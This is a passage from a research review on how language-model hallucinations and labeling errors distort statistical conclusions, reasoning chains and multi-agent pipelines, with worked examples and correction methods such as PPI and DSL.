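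In recommendation research, *HADSF* (Nie and Sun, 2025) used language models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to extract opinions from about 3 million product and restaurant reviews, then used those opinions to predict ratings. More hallucination did not consistently mean larger prediction errors, and smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones. Part of the reason may be how the paper measured hallucination. One measure counts any extracted topic missing from a fixed list as a hallucination, even if the review mentions it. The other compares each extracted opinion with the most similar passage in the review and gives a perfect score if the same words appear there, as they would if a model extracted "friendly" from "not friendly".

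*SimUSER* (2025) used language models to imitate people rating films. The ratings had larger errors for films the models didn't know, which the researchers identified by asking the models for each film's genre. Giving the models information about related films and earlier ratings made this difference smaller. Unknown films may also be harder to rate for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hallucination.

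Finance has many trading systems built on language models but little evidence on how false values affect their predictions. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found only one primary study that focused on hallucination. In a live test of stock picking, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that errors in retrieving data and calculating carried over into investment decisions. With simple prompts, the models' picks were only slightly better than chance. Results improved when people checked the output and gave the models a fixed method of analysis, but both changes were made together, so it is unclear how much the checking contributed.

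*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared unsupported claims in 52 trading decisions with later failures. The link was weaker than one might expect, which the paper attributes to a separate risk control that blocked or reduced many of the unsupported trades before they could fail. If so, a company that looked only at its losses would underestimate how often its model makes things up.

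## What false labels do to statistical conclusions

Researchers often have a language model label texts and then compare the labels across groups. A political scientist might have a model mark which speeches blame immigrants for crime, then test whether one party gives more such speeches. The model's labels are the outcome variable in this analysis rather than an input, and the analysis usually supports a claim about the world rather than producing a score for one person.

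Hallucination is only one of several reasons such labels can be wrong. The model may mark a speech that never mentions immigrants. It may also misapply the definition, or the definition may be so vague that two experts would disagree. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) traces labeling errors to the written guidelines, the human labels used for comparison, the prompt and the model. For ratings on a scale, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates ratings that are one step off, which often reflect a blurry boundary, from larger misses, which suggest that the model misunderstood the concept. A regression uses only the label, so the same statistics apply whatever caused the error.

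### How an effect can appear from nothing

Suppose two parties blame immigrants at the same rate, in 10% of their speeches. The model finds 90% of these speeches in each party, a share called its sensitivity. It wrongly labels 2% of party A's other speeches and 6% of party B's as blaming immigrants, perhaps because party B talks more about crime.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| All speeches | 5,000 | 5,000 |
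| Speeches that blame immigrants | 500 | 500 |
| Correctly marked | 450 | 450 |
| Wrongly marked | 90 | 270 |
| Recorded rate | 10.8% | 14.4% |

The recorded difference is 3.6 percentage points. If the parties were alike and the labels correct, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in ten million. The result would be highly significant by any journal's standard, but it comes entirely from the 4.6% of labels that are wrong.

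More data makes this worse. With 500 speeches per party, a gap of 3.6 points would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With 50,000, it almost certainly would be, because the confidence interval narrows around 3.6 points rather than zero.

Errors like these are differential, which means that their rate depends on another variable in the analysis, here the party. If the model had the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate in both parties, it could not create a difference on average, because

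recorded difference = true difference × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a true gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8.8. Noisy features weaken an association in a similar way.

### The condition for an unbiased estimate

*Benchmark Illusion* gives the general condition for a linear regression. Let e be the recorded label minus the true one, and let X stand for the variables that are supposed to explain the outcome. The estimates are unbiased if

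E[e | X] = 0

The errors must average zero for every combination of values of X, which means that false alarms and misses must cancel out within each group. In the example, the average error is +0.8 points for party A and +4.4 for party B, and the gap between the two is the false effect. If both averages were +4.4, the recorded rates would be too high, but the comparison between the parties would be right.

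The paper uses a simulated drug study of 10,000 patients to illustrate the problem. The labels record whether a patient's notes mention a bad reaction, and a logistic regression estimates how much a new antibiotic raises the risk. The true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of all labels flipped at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
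| 25% of reactions missed in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3% of reactions missed in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second set of labels makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous. The least accurate labels distort the conclusion least, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model for this kind of work.

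The first row also shows that equal error rates are not enough to prevent bias, although *Benchmark Illusion* paraphrases the condition that way. Flipping labels at random adds more false reactions where real ones are rare, so the average error still differs between the groups and the estimate shrinks.

Differential errors also occur in real data. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had labeled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The errors of ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 varied with the interviewees' characteristics, and small models trained on the sociologists' labels were more accurate and less biased. The language models are now very old, and they worked from machine translations.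 But the paper's practical argument still holds. A researcher needs expert labels to find out whether a model's errors are differential, and could use the same labels to train a small model instead.

### How often the conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labeling tasks, such as detecting humor, political ideology or a position on climate change, from 21 published social science datasets. Eighteen models, from ones with about a billion parameters up to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels with five to seven prompts per task.

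The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and one with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, at the usual 5% significance level.

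| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk weights both kinds equally. It was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, which is hardly better than random labels would give.

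Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was usually wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of them came within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

Better labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. In one task, some cases had a 50% risk despite an F1 score of 93%. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model's labels produced a false effect nearly 70% of the time.

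Prompt design had little influence. Whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was together accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the quality of the labels. But that model explained only 15% of the total variation, so most of what determines whether a conclusion is wrong remains unknown.

Even if the average influence is small, someone who wants a particular result can often get it by trying many combinations of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect. That figure includes the weakest models and comes from trying at least 90 combinations per hypothesis (18 models and at least five prompts). With only the seven best models, it was still 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register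 their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

### What the 31% measures

In his blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that results vary widely with the model and prompt but questions how Baumann and colleagues count errors. They treat the human labels as correct, but some came from crowdworkers whom a good model might outperform. A non-significant result with human labels also doesn't prove there is no effect, because a few hundred labeled texts may be too few to show a real difference. The 31% is therefore how often conclusions change when a model's labels replace human ones, which is not quite how often the model-based conclusions are false. Almost any small change in the labels can also flip a borderline result.

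Card also doubts some of the hypotheses. About half of them compare groups from the original data, such as male and female authors. The others split the texts by features such as whether they contain a certain word. That word can influence the model's label directly, making error rates more likely to differ between the groups, so the study may overstate the risk for well-motivated comparisons. Card suggests looking at random splits instead, where no true difference exists, but these would hide the problem because a model's errors can't depend on randomly assigned groups.

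Baumann and colleagues also report that a task's risk was unrelated to how well human labelers agreed on it. The evidence is weak because they had removed the texts on which labelers disagreed, and most of the tasks with measurable agreement ended up with a perfect score.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer errors. That may not be enough, because labels that are 95% correct can still produce a highly significant false effect in a large dataset, as the example of the two parties shows.

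### The same study with a different model

*Benchmark Illusion* repeated the labeling for two published studies with eight models each, keeping the data and the analysis the same. The first study was a trial of a reading program with 5,494 American pupils, which used essays to measure the pupils' skill at argument. With scores from human graders, the program's effect was 0.44. With the models' scores, it ranged from 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B. The benefit was significant with every model's scores, so the main conclusion did not change, but a school weighing the benefit against the cost could decide differently depending on which model scored the essays.

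The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human graders' scores (0.73, compared with 0.65 for Gemma), but Gemma's estimate was nearer to 0.44. If the graders were right, all eight models underestimated the program's effect. A researcher who ran several models as a check would have concluded from each that the program worked, without learning that all the estimates were too low.

The second study had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad, with a difference of 0.24. Labels from some of the models reproduced this result, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one, with officials connected more often to bad news. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B labeled half of the news fragments differently. Invented content alone can't explain that much disagreement, and the models probably applied different definitions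 of "attributing" news to an official. Crowdworkers produced the original labels, so the published result isn't certain to be right either.

Reducing such errors at the source should help. Cheng and colleagues tested this on nine tasks from management research. Repeatedly revising the guidelines raised agreement between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt made no significant difference. In their simulations, smaller labeling errors led to more accurate statistical estimates. This usually holds, but in the drug study the labels with the fewest errors gave worse estimates than the ones with random mistakes.

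They also looked for open models that could replace commercial ones, which may disappear. For every task where a closed model did best, they found at least one open model whose performance was not detectably different. Swapping one for the other could still change the results of a regression, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

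A researcher can correct for a model's errors without knowing their cause. This requires gold labels, which people have checked and treat as correct, for a random sample of the texts. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023 by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the researcher calculates the average of the model's labels and then adds the average error found in the gold sample. Let Ŷ be the model's label and Y the gold label. For N texts, n of them with gold labels, the estimated rate is

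(1/N) · Σ Ŷ + (1/n) · Σ (Y − Ŷ)

The first sum covers all the texts and the second only the gold sample. For party B, the first term is 14.4% and the second, the correction, averages −4.4 points, which gives the true rate of 10%. For party A, the correction is −0.8 points, and the false difference disappears.

The correction adds uncertainty to the estimate, because the average error is measured on a small gold sample. The table assumes that people label 500 randomly chosen speeches per party. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample.

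| Method | Expected difference (true value 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Gold labels only | 0 | 1.9 points |
| Model's labels with correction | 0 | 1.4 points |

The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 900 gold labels per party, so the model saves labeling some 400 speeches for each. But its standard error is twice that of the uncorrected estimate. A real difference would have to be about 3.9 points with the correction, or about 5.3 points with gold labels alone, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

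The correction helps only if the errors, Y − Ŷ, vary less than the gold labels. For a category that covers 10% of the texts, the basic formula gives a noisier estimate than using the gold labels alone once more than roughly 9% of the model's labels are wrong. Later versions avoid this by giving the model's labels a weight, which can fall to zero if they contain too little information.

### Design-based supervised learning

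Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced a related method called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It creates a corrected outcome for every text, which the researcher can then use in an ordinary regression:

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π) · (Y − Ŷ)

R is 1 if a person labeled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for labeling. If π is 0.1, each text labeled by a person represents ten texts, so its error counts ten times.

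If the model labels a speech 1 when the right label is 0, Ỹ is 1 if nobody checks the speech and 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 if someone does. A label of −9 makes no sense for a single speech, but Ỹ is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 one time out of ten, so its average is 0, the right label.

In DSL, Ŷ is usually the prediction of a second, simpler model rather than the language model's own label. The researcher trains this second model on the gold labels to predict the right label from the language model's output and the other variables. The prediction for each text comes from a version that was not trained on that text. The second model can learn, for example, that a "yes" for party B is less likely to be correct than one for party A.

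Both methods give valid results for large samples whatever errors the language model makes, including differential ones. They assume that the gold labels are right and that the researcher knows each text's chance of selection, which can't be zero. Checking only the speeches that look suspicious would break the second assumption. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, also warn against using the same gold labels to write the prompt and to evaluate it. A prompt tuned on those texts will make fewer errors on them than on the rest, so a correction based on them would be too small.

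### Whether the corrections are worth their cost

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. Mixing them with a model's labels without a correction produced false effects for 30–38% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. DSL lowered this rate considerably. Confidence-driven inference, which sends people the texts the model is most likely to have labeled wrongly, brought the rate to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels.

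However, the corrections reduced statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. On average, the researchers did best by discarding the model's labels and analyzing 1,000 human labels, but this still led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

Part of that lost power was never real, because the confidence intervals in an uncorrected analysis are too narrow, so it detects many effects but also reports some that don't exist. Card argues that the fair comparison is with human labels alone, and was surprised that DSL did slightly worse even there. Egami, who helped develop DSL, and Shin (2026) take the opposite view from Baumann and colleagues in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. They describe estimates from human labels alone as valid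 but inefficient, because they leave out every text that nobody checked.

The size of the datasets may explain some of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task and allowed the human labels to cover up to 70% of them, which left little for a model to add. Someone with a million texts and 1,000 human labels has more to gain from a model's labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that both corrections had little bias with large datasets. DSL often reduced bias more and gave more precise estimates, but its performance varied more from one dataset to another.

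### Keeping the model's probabilities

Some of the lost precision comes from recording only a label, which is the same whether the model gives a comment a 55% or a 99% probability of being hate speech. If a person decides that the 55% comment isn't hate speech, the error to correct is 1 when the label is used, but 0.55 when the probability is used. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) prompted three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to give a probability for each category, and compared regressions that used these probabilities with regressions that used only the most likely category.

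The table shows the typical error of the regression coefficients for Claude Sonnet 5, in percentage points. The researchers used 300 human labels for hate speech and 450 for reports of protests and similar events.

| Method | Hate speech, labels | Hate speech, probabilities | Events, labels | Events, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.51 | 5.16 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| PPI-style correction | 5.67 | 4.84 | 5.34 | 4.38 |
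| DSL-style correction | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.26 | 4.09 |
| Human labels only | 5.23 | n/a | 5.19 | n/a |

With either correction, probabilities gave smaller errors than labels for all three models on all three datasets. The improvement was 3.4–20.8% for PPI and 0.6–4.1% for DSL, which improved less because its second model already corrects some of the error. Without a correction, probabilities were better in only five of nine cases, so they don't replace human labels. To use probabilities, the researcher only has to ask for them and store them. They don't need to be well calibrated, as long as they carry some information about what people would decide.

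These results support DSL more than Baumann and colleagues' do, because here DSL beat human labels alone in every comparison. PPI with ordinary labels did worse than human labels alone on both datasets in the table, as expected when a model makes too many errors for the basic formula.

The uncorrected estimates for events had the smallest errors. With only 450 human labels, the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. Skipping the correction is still risky, because having the model label more texts doesn't remove the bias, and without human labels the researcher can't tell whether the bias is small.

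### Correcting without gold labels

Gold labels can be expensive, especially if only specialists can produce them. Egami and Shin propose a method that uses three or more imperfect labelers, such as different language models, instead of gold labels. It estimates each labeler's error rates from how often the labelers agree.

Three labelers answering a yes/no question can produce eight patterns of answers, from three yeses to three noes. The patterns' shares add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of yeses, and each labeler's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Under the method's assumptions, the seven independent shares determine the seven unknowns if the researcher knows that at least one labeler is better than chance.

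The method then rescales each answer. If X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, s is the labeler's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the new value is

M = (X − f) / (s − f)

For a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6%, a yes becomes 1.12 and a no becomes −0.07. These values average exactly 1 over the texts where yes is right and 0 over the others. Egami and Shin combine three labelers as

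H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

which has the same averages but is much less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rates. H then takes the place of the true label in the regression.

The method depends on the assumption that labelers make their mistakes independently, once the analysis accounts for the true label and measured features of the text, such as length or difficulty. This is weaker than assuming that the labelers are accurate, but it can easily fail. If three models all wrongly infer that a speech about crime blames immigrants, the method treats their agreement as evidence that it does. The eight models that all underestimated the reading program may have shared errors of this kind.

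Egami and Shin ran simulations in which the assumption held, using data on 12,973 political advertisements with a true coefficient of 1.314. The new method's 95% confidence interval contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote of the three best labelers. A majority vote of 15 labelers reached 53.8%, so adding more models to a vote doesn't solve the problem.

They also tried the method on 1,412 real complaints to Chinese officials, where nobody knows whether the assumption holds. The regression estimated how accusing local officials of wrongdoing affects whether a complaint is passed on to their superiors. The label was an input in this regression, but the method also allows it to be the outcome.

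| Labels used | Estimate | Share of 95% intervals containing the expert estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All expert labels | −1.039 | n/a |
| One language model at a time | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15.4–57.2% |
| DSL with 500 expert labels | −1.279 | 98.1% |
| Three language models, no expert labels | −0.844 | 86.2% |

The method did far better than any single model, but its intervals were too narrow to contain the expert estimate about 95% of the time, as they should. Two of the three models were versions of GPT-4, although Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families because related models tend to share errors. DSL was more reliable here but needed expert labels for 35% of the complaints.

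A fourth labeler lets researchers test the independence assumption, because the data then provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and there may be no values of the unknowns that fit all 15. Passing the test doesn't prove independence. If independence is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a few gold labels and using the models' combined answers as the prediction in DSL. The result is then valid in large samples even if the models share their errors, and good models make it more precise.

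## How a false statement spreads through a chain of reasoning or agents

A single false premise can invalidate a whole chain of reasoning, whereas a single false label rarely changes a regression. The premise may come from an extraction error, as in the example of the letter about enlarged ventricles, or the model may write it partway through its own reasoning.

### Why a model treats its own output as given

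A model draws each new token from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens already in its context:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ might be the first token of the user's question and xₜ the last token the model wrote. Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that the prompt has no special status once the model starts writing. A false sentence that the model wrote enters the calculation in the same way as a sentence from the radiology report. Krishnamurthy argues that the network's design neither pulls the text back towards the facts nor makes a deviation grow, so an error tends to carry forward. Experiments have found some errors that multiply and others that models correct.

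In an early demonstration, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The other two asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The correct answer to these was always no. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working through the problem, and ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%.

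After giving a wrong answer, GPT-4 and ChatGPT made false claims to support it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Overall, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false supporting claims as false when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

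A tendency to answer "no" could explain part of this result, since "no" is the wrong answer about the prime and the right one about the divisor. But it can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the models first answered "yes" and GPT-4 still recognized 74% of its false claims about senators and 94% of those about flights.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced ChatGPT's error rate to 9% and GPT-4's to 4%. In 55 of the 58 cases GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a claim that it could separately recognize as false.

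*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar pattern in long factual answers by checking the claims of Qwen3 models against the web. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models.

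The underlying rates are less alarming than the ratios. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The ratios imply rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model did better in both situations. The smallest model's ratio couldn't exceed 1.35, because a rate of 74% can't rise above 100%. Some of the link between successive errors may come from the subject, because a model that knows little about one part of a person's life will probably make several errors in a row there. In a further experiment, a stronger model adjusted the choice of tokens where it disagreed sharply with the original model, and later unsupported claims fell by 35–74%. This suggests that errors in the text cause later ones, although the stronger model may also have contributed some knowledge.

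### The arithmetic of compounding

In the simplest model of a long task, each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, which falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The last column of the table shows this number of steps for s = 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps until the chance falls below 50% |
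|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

People often cite this formula as a reason to distrust long chains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to show that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

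The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that steps fail independently and that the model never corrects itself. It overestimates the chain's accuracy if errors make further errors more likely, and underestimates it if the model corrects its mistakes.

### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the first possibility with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been 99% on every turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn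 69.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore counted only once, but the models still became less accurate as the task went on.

A model may become less accurate during a conversation because the conversation is getting longer or because its earlier answers contain mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models had still become less accurate by turn 100, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in these large models.

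In self-conditioning, a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. This is expected from next-token prediction, because a list full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

When Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, errors in the history no longer lowered their accuracy at turn 100, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The models may also have handled each turn independently, since the software deleted their thinking from earlier turns and they didn't refer back to their previous answers.

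Telling a model to check its previous total helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting older turns from the conversation worked better, but this is possible only when later steps don't need them. A hospital that sends each report to the model in a separate request gets this benefit automatically, while one that processes a hundred reports in a single conversation may get worse entries towards the end.

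Adding numbers is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed attempts by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test with research questions), 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test with simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be copying its own behavior or may lack a better approach.

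### When models correct themselves

Models can be less likely to correct an error when it appears to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake seemed to be the model's own. At that average rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes would recover from only about 28% of identical ones in its own text. Although the prompt and the answer enter the same calculation, the text includes markers that show who is speaking, and models respond to them.

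The cause seems to be mainly post-training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example answers that developers use to train assistants. The typical example contained none, while typical examples written by reasoning models contained 30 to 170. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models could often correct such mistakes.

The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models apparently can't easily recognize most of the natural errors they leave uncorrected, at least without someone pointing to the specific claim, as Zhang and colleagues did.

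Reasoning models recover much more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, changed it, for example by adding a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact, and let the model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

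The recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After one false statement about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. A false fact also made the remaining reasoning 11–66% longer in eight of the models and about five times as long in the ninth.

These results suggest that snowballing is now much rarer than in 2023 on problems a model can check for itself. They are less informative about a false premise in a patient's record. A model can refute a false rule about multiplication by multiplying, but if a record misreports a scan that showed normal ventricles, the model can't discover the error by reasoning alone. It has the same difficulty with a fact it only half remembers. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for examining reasoning, describes a model that gave some statistics with the remark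 "but I'm not sure". The model later restated them as confirmed without finding new evidence, and reached a wrong answer. This is a single case, but it shows that a reasoning model can still use its own guess as a premise.

### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A user who checks a model's reasoning for errors needs to know whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Tsui's experiment shows that it can. In one part, Tsui planted a wrong step in a longer solution to a math problem, and models without built-in reasoning often continued from it to a wrong answer.

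von Recum and colleagues found a subtler effect. In one condition, another model reworded the reasoning without changing its content. This reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts. Normally about 15% of the sentences expressed doubt. In the reworded text it was 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 8% of the next sentences. Most of them also stopped reasoning much sooner. The wording therefore affected the answer even though the facts and steps were the same.

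The model that continues the reasoning also matters. A strong model given the first 30% of a weak model's altered reasoning got 97% of the problems right by the same majority measure, compared with 99% when it continued its own. A weak model that continued the strong model's reasoning got 67% right, slightly more than the 65% it got by itself.

So the written steps influence the answer but don't fully determine it. They may not even contain a valid argument for it. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Reading the steps can reveal a false premise, but finding none is weak evidence that the answer is right.

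### Step-by-step reasoning on health records

Reasoning helps most in mathematics and programming, but explicitly asking for it can make models worse at extracting information from a patient's notes. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included classifying notes, extracting findings and answering questions. Each model did them once with an instruction to return only the answer and once with an instruction to reason step by step first.

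Of the 95 models, 82 did worse with the reasoning. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models generally lost more. The 13 that improved gained at most 2.2 points. The loss was also larger where a model wrote more, even though the researchers compared both kinds of answer on the same notes.

To see what went wrong, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check the reasoning of four models on three tasks that involved predicting death and diagnosing disease. The table shows how often o3 found each type of error.

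| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Important evidence omitted | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

Me-LLaMA is a medical model trained mainly to answer questions, not to read long records. The other three models invented information far more often than they omitted it. Some models treated an illness from the patient's past as a current one. That mistake is easy to make in a long record and dangerous to base a diagnosis on. A clinician who reviewed a sample agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, but that figure doesn't show how many errors o3 missed.

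The audit makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that invented evidence lowered the scores. Some of the loss may have come from the scoring, which for some tasks measured how closely the wording matched a reference answer. The results also don't show that reasoning is harmful in general, since several Qwen3 models did better with their built-in thinking switched on. When instructed to return only the answer, Qwen3 8B scored 40.0 with thinking and 33.9 without. A simple request to explain each step lowered most models' scores, including those of models that had already reasoned before they answered. For extracting records, it seems best to test both settings on documents with known values.

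### From one agent to the next

Companies often divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions. For example, one reads the documents, another does calculations and a third writes the report. An agent that receives only the previous agent's text can't check a claim against the source documents.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured what happens to a false figure in a chain of four agents. A "researcher" agent extracted numbers from company filings, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" turned them into a report, and a "reviewer" checked the report for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions after the first stage, most of them by 15–40%. In one example, they changed Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculated a cost increase of 8.3%, the writer attributed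 the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approved the report, which was coherent.

GPT-4o then checked the output of each stage for suspicious claims, without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the final report. Most of the drop came in the first two handoffs, when a plain number became part of a calculation and then of an explanation.

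Part of this decline may be harmless, because a later agent sometimes leaves a false figure out. In a second experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final report, even though nothing had checked them. But searching the report for an altered figure can miss a percentage that an agent calculated from it, so more than 60.7% of the altered figures may have affected the report.

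A program that compared the figures with reference values after every handoff and passed on corrections reduced survival to 16.2%, while a check only at the end left it at 58.4%. This comparison favors early checks because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. Given their separate detection rates, the three repeated checks would together have caught 89% of the errors if their misses had been independent. They caught 76.9%, hardly more than the 75.4% that the first check caught alone, because they tended to miss the same figures.

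The experiment covers only large numerical errors in finance, with agents that work in a fixed order. Singh and Pawar expect a false claim in shared memory to spread further, because every agent that later reads the memory would receive the claim. This is plausible, but their system had no shared memory, so they didn't measure it.

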